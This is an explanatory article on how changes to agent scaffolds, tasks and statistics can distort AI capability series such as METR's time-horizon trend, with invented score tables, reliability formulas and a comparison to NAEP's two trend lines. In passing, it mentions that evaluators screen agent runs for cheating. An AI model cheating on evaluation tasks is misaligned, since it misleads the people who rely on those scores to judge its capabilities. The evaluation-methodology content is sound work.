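# Updating the scaffolds behind AI capability series without breaking the trend

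## What a capability series measures and how a new scaffold can break it

A capability series plots the scores of successive AI models, all on one scale, against the models' release dates. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks how long a software task can be before the models available at the time start to fail at it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the series in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, arguing that such a measure is useful because many AI developers have committed to basing their safeguards on their models' measured capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026.

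A model needs a scaffold to attempt such tasks. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and runs its steps, and it improves over time too. If the maintainer of a series keeps the old scaffold, newer models may score below what they can do, but if the maintainer switches to a better one, the next point on the chart reflects both better software and a better model. The chart alone cannot show how much each contributed to the rise. Statisticians who track prices face a similar problem when a shop replaces a product with an improved version, and so do testing bodies when an exam changes.

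### Models, scaffolds and runs

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It cannot open a file or start a program by itself. A scaffold, which some evaluators call a harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and loop of actions that the model lacks. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task, then repeatedly extracts a command from the model's reply, runs it on a computer and returns the output to the model. Kwa and colleagues call the model and scaffold together an "agent".

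A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of time or tokens. The token budget is the number of tokens the agent is allowed to use. When METR compared several scaffolds in February 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5 16 million. An agent can fail a task that it would have completed with a larger budget, so the budget is as much a part of the set-up as the scaffold.

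METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the series is published, describes how METR tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks, choose a scaffold for it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Staff then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the results for cheating before computing a score.

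The simplest scaffolds follow a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the model alternates between thoughts and actions. An action interacts with the outside world and returns an observation. A thought only adds text to the context, the running record that the model reads before its next step. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the model had three actions: search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, lookup found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and finish submitted an answer. The model would reason about which page it needed, search for it, read the result, reason about what was still missing, and repeat until it could answer.

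METR's own Triframe is more elaborate. METR built it for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Before every action, an adviser writes a plan. Actors then propose six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it, to widen the range of ideas. Raters give every command two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average. The same model plays all the roles, so one Triframe step generates considerably more text than one step of a ReAct loop.

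These differences show up in scores. Yao and colleagues tested the same Google model, PaLM-540B, on the same questions in several ways. It answered 25.7% correctly when it could act but not write thoughts, 27.4% with ReAct, and 35.1% with a scheme that started with ReAct and, if ReAct reached no answer within a set number of steps, used the most common of many answers sampled from memory. Each score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and none of the three is more properly PaLM's score than the others. The best arrangement also depended on the model. Two smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct than with any of the three alternatives, until further training on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts made ReAct the best of the four. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report more generally that a scaffold that helps one model a great deal may do little for another, or even hinder it.

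### The time horizon and its trend

METR's scale is the time horizon: the human completion time of tasks that a model has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing. To place a model on it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities differing by ratios. (Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates.) It then scores each run as a pass or a fail and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

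$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task and *p* is the agent's chance of completing it. For each agent, METR estimates *h*, the 50% time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes on METR's original tasks. For a task of exactly that length, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is σ(0), or one half. Calculating the chance for any other length requires *β*. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. A model with that slope and GPT-5's horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 27 minutes and about a 25% chance of completing one that takes eight hours.

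The figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, and an agent that succeeds usually works several times faster than a person would. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

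GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, some 3,300 times as long. On a linear axis, the early models would all appear near zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal distances, so steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. An exponential trend fitted their data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Growth has since sped up. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

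Because the scale is logarithmic, a scaffold's effect can be stated in calendar time. Suppose a new scaffold lengthened a model's horizon by 30%. That equals 78 days of progress at a doubling time of 207 days, or about six weeks at 3.6 months. If every model gained 30% and the maintainer reran them all, the whole line would move up without changing slope. If only the models released after the switch got the benefit, the fitted line would tilt, and the doubling time would come out too short.

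### Comparability against validity

A capability series is comparable over time if the same score means the same thing at different dates, and valid if its scores reflect what the models can do. Adopting a better scaffold makes the newest score more valid but no longer comparable with the older ones.

METR faced this choice in the first version of its series. It ran most models through Modular, a simple loop much like ReAct. But o1-preview and o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from their environment, so METR favored validity and gave them different scaffolds, using Triframe for o1. Some readers still doubted the results because METR did not use Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR tried both, and neither made a statistically significant difference for the two models it tested.

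Freezing the scaffold keeps the procedure the same, but it does not guarantee that scores stay comparable either. If an old scaffold suits new models worse than it suited old ones, a score of 50 today indicates a more capable model than a score of 50 did two years ago.

A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Model X is older than Model Y, and Scaffold B replaces Scaffold A. Scores are out of 100.

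| Invented scores | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Model Y | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Progress from X to Y | 5 | 18 | |

The maintainer scored model X on scaffold A when X came out, switched to scaffold B, and then scored model Y. The published series rises 20 points, from 40 to 60. Measured on A, the progress from X to Y is 5 points, and the change of scaffold accounts for the other 15. Measured on B, the progress is 18 points, and the change of scaffold accounts for only 2. Both accounts are correct. They differ by 13 points because B raises Y's score by 15 points and X's by only 2, which evaluators call a model–scaffold interaction. If B had added 2 points to each model's score, progress would have been 5 points on either scaffold, and the maintainer could simply have subtracted the 2 from the published rise.

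One could defend the 20 points as the combined progress of model and software, but they overstate progress in models on either scaffold. The chart then contains a series break, which is a jump or change of slope caused by a change in the measurement rather than in the models. This one would be hard to spot by eye because it coincides with the release of a new model, where readers expect a rise.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability captures something related to capability rather than capability itself, and that none has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. If so, the 5 points between 40 and 45 may not be the same amount of improvement as 5 points higher up. This is a reason not to treat 18 points as exactly 3.6 times as much progress as 5, even in a series with no scaffold change.

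### New scaffolds, new tasks and new statistics

Maintainers rarely change only the scaffold. They also replace tasks that have become too easy for newer models, and revise the statistical model that turns passes and fails into a score. Any of these changes can break a series, and the remedies differ.

A change of statistical model is the easiest to isolate. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modeling assumptions that the penalty tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR could refit every curve to results it already had, without rerunning any agents.

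New tasks are harder to deal with. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the trend steeper. The same release moved METR's runs from Vivaria, its in-house platform, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and the scaffolding changed too. A reader could not tell from the two trend lines alone how much of the difference came from the tasks, the platform or the scaffolding.

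METR could separate the effect of the platform from that of the new tasks because it ran some models on both platforms. It concluded that the platform explained a relatively small share of the change, and that new tasks and random noise explained most of it. The results for o3 resemble the invented table. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 on the old tasks, but raised it from 116 to 119 on the new ones. The new tasks therefore added 22 minutes on Vivaria and 41 on Inspect. Much of that difference may be noise, since the confidence interval around the 78 alone runs from 39 to 150 minutes. Still, in a paired comparison across the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

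METR's November update changed the tasks again, adding some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had already warned that its previous suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

When only the tasks change, a maintainer can compare old and new models on the tasks that both suites share. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and edited 53, leaving 102 unchanged. When the scaffold changes, a maintainer can't make a similar comparison from stored results, because the scaffold affects every run. Filling the empty cells of the two-by-two table requires new runs, either of the old model on the new scaffold or of the new model on the old one, and the old model may no longer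 be available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold to run.

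## Deciding what the series should hold constant

Before testing a new scaffold, a maintainer has to decide what each point on the chart should represent, because the same rise can be an error in one kind of series and the correct result in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar order of work for agent leaderboards, in which evaluators first settle what a score means, then identify which uncertainties threaten that meaning, and only then pay for more runs.

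### Four possible targets

In the previous section's invented example, scaffold B replaced scaffold A. Model X scored 40 on A and 42 on B, and the newer model Y scored 45 and 60. Suppose A was the best scaffold available when X came out, and X's developer sold the model with it. Y's developer sells Y with its own cheaper scaffold, on which Y scores 55. The measured progress from X to Y then has four possible values, depending on which scaffolds are used in the comparison.

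| What a point stands for | Model X | Model Y | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model on one frozen scaffold (A) | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| The model on the best scaffold of its day | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| The model averaged over a set of scaffolds (A and B) | 41 | 52.5 | 11.5 |
| The model and scaffold as sold | 40 | 55 | 15 |

The rise of 20 points overstated progress in models. But 20 is correct for a series that tracks the best scaffold available at the time, and switching to B doesn't break that series. The maintainer has to adopt better scaffolds promptly, though. If B had been available for two years before the switch, two years of software improvement would appear on the chart as part of the next model's gain.

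A risk assessor needs to know the highest score a model can reach on any available scaffold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more. If model Y is tested on scaffold A, it scores 45 and doesn't get the safeguards, even though anyone with scaffold B can get it to score 60. A buyer should instead look at the 55 that Y scores on its developer's scaffold. The developer may have picked that scaffold for price or speed, and the 60 is no use to a buyer who can't run B.

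A forecaster who wants to know what AI systems will be able to do in 2028 should extrapolate the best-scaffold line. But that trend will continue only if models and scaffolds together keep improving at their past pace, and the line can't show how much of the rise came from scaffolds. To find that out, the forecaster also needs scores from a frozen scaffold.

The average over scaffolds suits a researcher who wants to compare the models themselves. Hardy and colleagues analyze this target with generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics that divides the variation in scores among its sources. They estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

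$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n_i + \sigma^2_{MA}/n_a + \sigma^2_e/(n_i n_a)}$$

Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, $\sigma^2_{IM}$ is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than on others, $\sigma^2_{MA}$ is the model–scaffold interaction, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variance. The benchmark has $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except the model–scaffold interaction, which only more scaffolds can reduce. If $\sigma^2_M$ were 1 and $\sigma^2_{MA}$ were 0.5, a benchmark with one scaffold could not exceed a reliability of 0.67, however many tasks it had. Four scaffolds would raise the maximum to 0.89.

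Hardy and colleagues analyzed results for nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent scores. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking particular pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models alone. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of how models and scaffolds interact are rough. Still, these leaderboards are much more reliable for a buyer comparing finished products than for a researcher comparing models.

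The formula leaves out the average effect of a scaffold, since a scaffold that lifts every model equally doesn't change their ranking. In a series, though, that effect matters whenever the scaffold changes between two points. Averaging over scaffolds also requires choosing which ones to include, and the average drifts if that set changes from year to year. The maintainer ends up freezing four scaffolds instead of one and doing four times as many runs.

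### The case for a locked scaffold

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on long tasks can't support comparisons between models unless evaluators disclose the scaffold. The paper accepts either a locked-harness protocol, which runs every model on one specified scaffold, or a factorial protocol, which varies both models and scaffolds and reports how much each contributed. Both designs should include a "harness card" that records the set-up under seven headings, including the tools, the step and task budgets, the retry rules and when a human must approve an action.

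The main concern is telling whether a gain comes from the model or the scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another on a standard scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. A reader who didn't know the scaffold had changed could easily mistake that gain for a new generation of model.

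Disclosure is the easiest part of the proposal to accept, because it takes little effort and helps whatever the target is. METR's series shows why a vague description isn't enough. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which presents the series, describes the scaffold for o1 and o1-preview as a slight modification of Modular. Few readers would guess from this that METR used the far more elaborate Triframe for o1.

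Locking the scaffold is a stronger measure, and it rests on the premise that a scaffold shared by all models drops out of the comparison. Part of it does. Write the score of model *m* on scaffold *a* as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction:

$$S(m,a) = \mu + M_m + A_a + I_{ma}$$

The difference between models X and Y on the same scaffold is then

$$S(Y,a) - S(X,a) = (M_Y - M_X) + (I_{Ya} - I_{Xa})$$

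The scaffold effect $A_a$ is gone, but the interaction remains. In the invented example, the models are 11.5 points apart on average but 5 points apart on A, and the interaction accounts for the 6.5-point difference. Locking therefore works for a trend if interactions are small or don't grow or shrink systematically with release date. Interactions aren't always negligible. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which adding one search tool reversed the order of two models on SWE-bench Pro.

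Advocates of locking also tend to favor simple scaffolds, because they assume a simple scaffold gives no model special help. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, recommends mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent, for comparing models. There is good evidence that elaborate scaffolds can hide differences between models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable mock server, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Fixed code in the scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

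The scoring was also at fault because it checked the form of a submission but not whether the records were right. The team then left all these decisions to the model and compared the submissions with the true records. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 to zero on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing only the scaffold or only the scoring was not enough. The team concludes that a score describes a model only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark claims to test. When it doesn't, evaluators should either give it those decisions or present the score as a property of the whole system. A maintainer who froze a scaffold like the original would get a flat line near the ceiling, no matter how fast models improved.

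A thin, shared scaffold makes the source of a score easier to trace, but it isn't neutral either. In the repaired benchmark, models had to write out the entire cleaned set of records themselves, so a model could score zero because it made poor decisions or just because it failed at a long copying task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also point out Epoch AI's warning that mini-SWE-agent's design choices suit some models better than others.

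### The case against it

The usual objection to locking the scaffold is that a scaffold suits the generation of models it was written for. METR departed from Modular for o1-preview and o1 for roughly this reason. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who endorse locking only in part, add that Anthropic redesigned components of Claude Code as its models improved. They also report that Anthropic separated the model from the scaffold in a later product because the assumptions built into scaffolds soon become outdated.

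These examples make the premise plausible but don't establish how much a stale scaffold distorts a trend. A handicap that changes with release date could bend the line either way, and we can't determine the direction from the scaffold's age alone. The scaffold might lack tools that new models know how to use, which would make progress look too slow. Or an old scaffold full of checks and reminders might help weak models but do little for strong ones, in which case the same models on a bare scaffold would show a steeper rise.

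A newer objection is that developers now train models with particular scaffolds, so a shared scaffold tests each model outside the setup it was trained for. Training can make a model work better with a particular scaffold. Small versions of PaLM did badly with ReAct until Yao and colleagues trained them on successful ReAct attempts. It is less clear whether this matters much for today's leading models. The 9.5-point gain from Claude Code fits the objection, but it would also appear if Claude Code were a better scaffold for every model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mention a scaffold tuned around one model that produced a lower score with another, but in that case the developers had fitted the scaffold to the model, while the objection is about models trained to fit a scaffold.

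A fairer test would run several companies' models on several companies' scaffolds and check whether models do better on their own company's scaffold. METR's trial of Claude Code and Codex found no statistically significant gain for the two models it tested, which is weak evidence against a large advantage on METR's tasks. If the advantage exists, it distorts a trend only to the extent that it has grown. The objections give a maintainer good reason to check a frozen scaffold regularly, but they don't show that freezing fails.

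### Holding effort constant instead of software

METR instead fits the scaffold to each model separately. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the aim is to give the agent its best shot at the tasks. Staff choose from scaffolds including ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, then adjust the chosen one to remove spurious failures caused by the set-up, such as a model repeatedly writing commands in a format the scaffold can't read.

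METR keeps the practice tasks (the development set) separate from the test tasks because people who adjust a scaffold while watching the test tasks can fit it to their quirks. This would inflate scores, especially for the models that received the most adjustment. After the final runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and several reviewers examine any run that keyword searches, language models or staff have flagged as possible cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs alone could in theory finish in about a day.

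Two models that go through this procedure may run on quite different software, but skilled people can put the same effort into getting good results from each. The procedure comes close to measuring each model on the best scaffold of its day, and it avoids stale scaffolds. But it also makes the series depend on that effort, which outsiders can't see and even the staff may struggle to keep steady.

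METR's 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini shows how much work on the scaffold can affect a score. METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. Within days, a small amount of scaffold work had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A team that stopped earlier would have published lower scores for the same models. An assessor comparing such a score with a threshold can treat it only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

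The episode also shows that "equal effort" is ambiguous. It can mean spending the same amount of staff time on each model, such as 40 hours, or working on each model until further changes stop helping. An unusual model like o1-preview may still have many fixable failures after 40 hours, while a familiar one needs only ten. The second definition fits the best-scaffold target better because it leaves a similar amount of untapped ability in each model.

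Readers can check either version if the maintainer publishes a log of the development work. The log should give the hours and tokens spent, every scaffold variant tried, the development-set score after each change and the rule for stopping. A simple rule could be to stop once three successive changes have each added less than two points. Sorting a sample of each model's failed final runs into spurious and genuine failures would then show whether the process left one model with more spurious failures than another.

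The same number of staff hours can produce better elicitation over time, because staff learn and their tools improve. A maintainer can test for this by occasionally having current staff elicit an old model from scratch. If the model scores far above its published figure, part of the trend comes from better elicitation.

### Publishing two series

A maintainer who can't choose between a frozen measure and an updated one can publish both. The United States has done this since the 1980s with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students to track achievement nationwide. Haertel (2016) recounts in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that a new contractor changed the assessment so much in 1984 that nobody knew whether its results would be comparable with earlier ones. The contractor therefore kept giving the old version to a smaller sample, including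 the tape recordings that read out the questions and set the pace. The old version became the long-term trend assessment, and the redesigned test became main NAEP.

Main NAEP changed again in the early 1990s, toward more demanding reasoning, and began new trend lines. The long-term test kept its objectives from around 1980. Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, cites a comparison in which expert reviewers rated 70% of the long-term test's mathematics questions for 13-year-olds as simple recall, compared with 42% of main NAEP's questions for eighth graders.

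In mathematics, scores rose faster on main NAEP than on the long-term test. Beaton and Chromy (2010), in *NAEP Trends*, put main NAEP on the long-term test's scale by matching the average and spread of scores in 1990, and then fitted a straight line to each series. Fourth graders gained 1.48 points a year on main NAEP, while 9-year-olds gained 0.78 on the long-term test. Eighth graders gained 0.92 points a year on main NAEP, and 13-year-olds gained 0.68 on the long-term test. In reading, the trends did not differ significantly at any level.

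Of the six comparisons, only the two in mathematics showed statistically significant differences, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But each series had few test years, which made differences hard to detect, and the raw gap among the youngest students is large. Both tests stood at 230 in 1990. Main NAEP then rose 28 points by 2009, while the long-term test rose 13 points by 2008.

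Shepard thinks the steeper line fits what reformers hoped new mathematics standards would achieve, though she cautions that the data can't prove the cause. The tests also sampled different groups of students at different times of year. She is more confident that nobody would have seen these gains in the long-term test alone, or in one series that blended the two. A blend would also have made it harder to see which states were improving most on the new material, since the relation between the old and new tests may vary by state. Maintainers of AI series face the same risk if a scaffold helps one developer's models more than another's.

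The second series was fairly cheap. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) puts the average cost of a NAEP assessment at $31.8 million, but explains that the long-term test costs relatively little because it uses only national samples and typically needs no new questions. NAEP still postponed the round due in 2016, mainly for budgetary reasons. When the test went ahead in 2020, it tested 9- and 13-year-olds just before the pandemic closed schools, which gave later rounds an unusually good baseline. In 2025 the governing board dropped the round planned for 2029 to save money, the education news site K-12 Dive reported.

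The age of the tests was also a problem. Haertel argues that reusing the same test forms through the 1990s made them steadily more obsolete and may have weakened NAEP's ability to measure change. In 2004 the board suspended the long-term science test because much of its content was out of date. The reading and mathematics tests needed new procedures, which NAEP linked to the old ones with a bridge study. Albert Beaton, who helped run NAEP, is known for the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure," but he added in the next sentence that it was impossible to follow precisely.

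For an AI series, the equivalent is to run every new model on both the frozen scaffold and the current one. With a suite like METR's, this takes about 1,000 extra runs per model, and maintainers also have to keep the old software working as developers change how their models connect to it. In the invented example, a maintainer who had also run model X on B could publish a rise of 5 points on one line and 18 on the other, and readers would see that the measured rise depends on the scaffold.

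Haertel points out that both supporters and critics of school reform may want to know whether children can still do traditional arithmetic, so the old test is interesting in itself. The parallel with AI is limited, because hardly anyone needs to know what a 2026 model can do on a 2024 scaffold. The frozen AI line is useful mainly for separating progress in models from progress in software, and a maintainer who can't afford to run it for every release could run it on a few models each year.

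The table matches each purpose to a target. In every row the tasks and the scoring also stay the same.

| Purpose | Target | What to hold constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | The model on the best scaffold of its day | The rule for when elicitation stops | The score is only a floor, and weak elicitation lowers it |
| Forecast what AI systems will be able to do | The model on the best scaffold of its day, with a frozen series beside it | The elicitation rule for one line, the scaffold and token budget for the other | Every new model needs two sets of runs |
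| Measure progress in models alone | The model on one frozen scaffold, or averaged over a fixed set if interactions are large | The scaffold or set of scaffolds, and the token budget | Old scaffolds may suit new models differently |
| Choose a product | The model and scaffold as sold | The buyer's limits on price and time | The score can't show which part caused an improvement |

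## Checking whether a new scaffold helps every model equally

A maintainer who moves a series to a new scaffold has to convert the old scores to the new scaffold's level. The simplest way is to add the same number to every old score or, on a ratio scale like the time horizon, multiply every old score by the same factor. This works only if the new scaffold helps every model equally. In the invented example, scaffold B raised model X's score by 2 points and model Y's by 15. Adding 2 points to every old score would leave Y 13 points below its actual score on B, and adding 15 would put X 13 points above its own. A maintainer should therefore find out how much the gain varies between models before linking the two versions.

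This check matters most when a series is meant to measure only the models, because a series that uses the best scaffold available at each date counts scaffold improvements as progress anyway.

### Estimating the interaction

The previous section's formula for a score left out noise. A model that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once, so the full version has one more term:

$$S(m,a) = \mu + M_m + A_a + I_{ma} + \varepsilon_{ma}$$

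Subtracting model *m*'s score on scaffold A from its score on B gives the model's gain. The model effect cancels:

$$g_m = (A_B - A_A) + (I_{mB} - I_{mA}) + \text{noise}$$

The term $A_B - A_A$ is the same for every model, so it cancels in turn when the maintainer subtracts one model's gain from another's:

$$D = g_Y - g_X$$

Only the interaction and the noise remain. In the example, *D* is 15 − 2, or 13 points. Statisticians call *D* a difference in differences.

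All four combinations of model and scaffold should run on the same tasks. For each task *i*, let *y* be the share of runs that pass. The maintainer calculates

$$d_i = (y_{i,YB} - y_{i,YA}) - (y_{i,XB} - y_{i,XA})$$

and averages it over the *n* tasks to get *D*. The standard error of *D* is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. A hard task tends to lower all four scores, so its difficulty mostly drops out of $d_i$. If each model ran on different tasks, that difficulty would return as noise.

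With more models and scaffolds, the interaction for one pair is its score minus the model's average, minus the scaffold's average, plus the overall average. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used this formula on seven scaffolds and ten models, tested on 274 office, software and other work tasks. The small model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 across the scaffolds, the scaffold Goose averaged 62.5 across the models, and the overall average was 65.0. If the model and scaffold effects simply added up, Qwen on Goose would have scored 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0, or 50.3. It scored 25.9, an interaction of about −24 points.

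Whether a scaffold appears to help two models equally depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose a new scaffold triples every model's odds of passing. A model that passed half the tasks now passes 75%, and a model that passed 90% now passes 96%. The gains are 25 points and 6 points, even though both models' odds tripled. A maintainer should therefore run the test on the scale of the published series. For time horizons, *D* is the difference between the two models' values of log(*h* on B / *h* on A). To estimate its uncertainty, the maintainer can redraw the tasks at random many times, refit the four curves each time and see how much *D* varies.

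Many comparisons allow for too little noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as switching the scaffold, while switching the model changed 26%. They calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 5 points between two scaffolds 80% of the time. An interaction is harder to detect because *D* contains the noise of two gains. If these are independent and equally noisy, the smallest detectable interaction is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 7 points. With 50 tasks, it would be roughly 20 points.

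### Large gaps on public leaderboards

Some of the largest gaps between scaffolds appear on leaderboards, where many teams run the same models on their own scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) audited 254 submissions to SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real problems reported in software projects on GitHub. Among all models that appeared with at least two scaffolds on the 500-task Verified version, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a gap of 29.8 points. By comparison, the scores of the top 30 submissions span 8.8 points.

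The team then tested nine cases in which two models had both run on the same two scaffolds. In six of them, the gap between the scaffolds still differed significantly between the models after a correction for multiple tests. Some of these differences were large enough to reverse the order of the scaffolds. Agentless and epam-ai-run swapped places between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with the gap changing by 15.1 points, and AutoCodeRover and epam-ai-run also swapped places between two models. The team concludes that a fixed correction for each scaffold can't turn these submissions into a ranking of models.

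The researchers stress that the data are observational. Submitting teams choose a model and scaffold together and may tune each to suit the other, so a gap between two submissions also reflects the teams' effort and access to the models. Only 46% of the Verified submissions record a single usable model name. The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs.

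Another reason for caution is that all three interactions the paper describes in detail involve epam-ai-run, whose three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. These submissions under one scaffold's name differ by up to 116 tasks, which is more than any of the three interactions. The team averaged such repeats, and when it used the best submission instead, five of the nine interactions were still significant. The audit is good evidence that interactions exist, but weaker evidence of how large an interaction a maintainer would find between two fixed versions of a scaffold.

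Hardy and colleagues looked beyond software. Their variance decomposition covers 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks from many sources. For the nine, they estimate what they call inter-scaffold reliability. It is the correlation one would expect between models' scores on two randomly chosen scaffolds that run the same tasks:

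$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n_i}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{IM}/n_i + \sigma^2_{MA} + \sigma^2_e/n_i}$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in the earlier reliability formula. Here $\sigma^2_{IM}$, the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, counts toward agreement because a model that happens to suit the chosen tasks will do well on both scaffolds.

The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. Both are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947, respectively.

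More tasks can't make up for having only two or three scaffolds. As $n_i$ grows, inter-scaffold reliability approaches $\sigma^2_M/(\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MA})$, the same limit as in the earlier formula for a single scaffold. Extra tasks measure the models' performance with the same scaffolds more precisely, but don't show how the models would rank with another one. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would raise the reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

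Inter-scaffold reliability can mislead the maintainer of a capability series in two ways. It is low when the models have similar scores, even if the interaction between model and scaffold is small. It can also be close to 1 when a new scaffold widens the gaps between models, because it is a correlation. If scaffold B adds 2 points to a model that scored 40, 15 to one that scored 45, and even more to better models, the ranking stays the same but the trend becomes much steeper. A maintainer therefore needs each model's gain as well as the correlation.

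### What controlled experiments found

Running every model on every scaffold keeps the results from depending on which combinations teams choose. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered his hypotheses and tested five models on three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The same change raised GPT-5.5's score by less than 2 points. A statistical model that allowed scaffold effects to differ between AI models fit the results significantly better than one that assumed equal effects (*p* < 0.0001).

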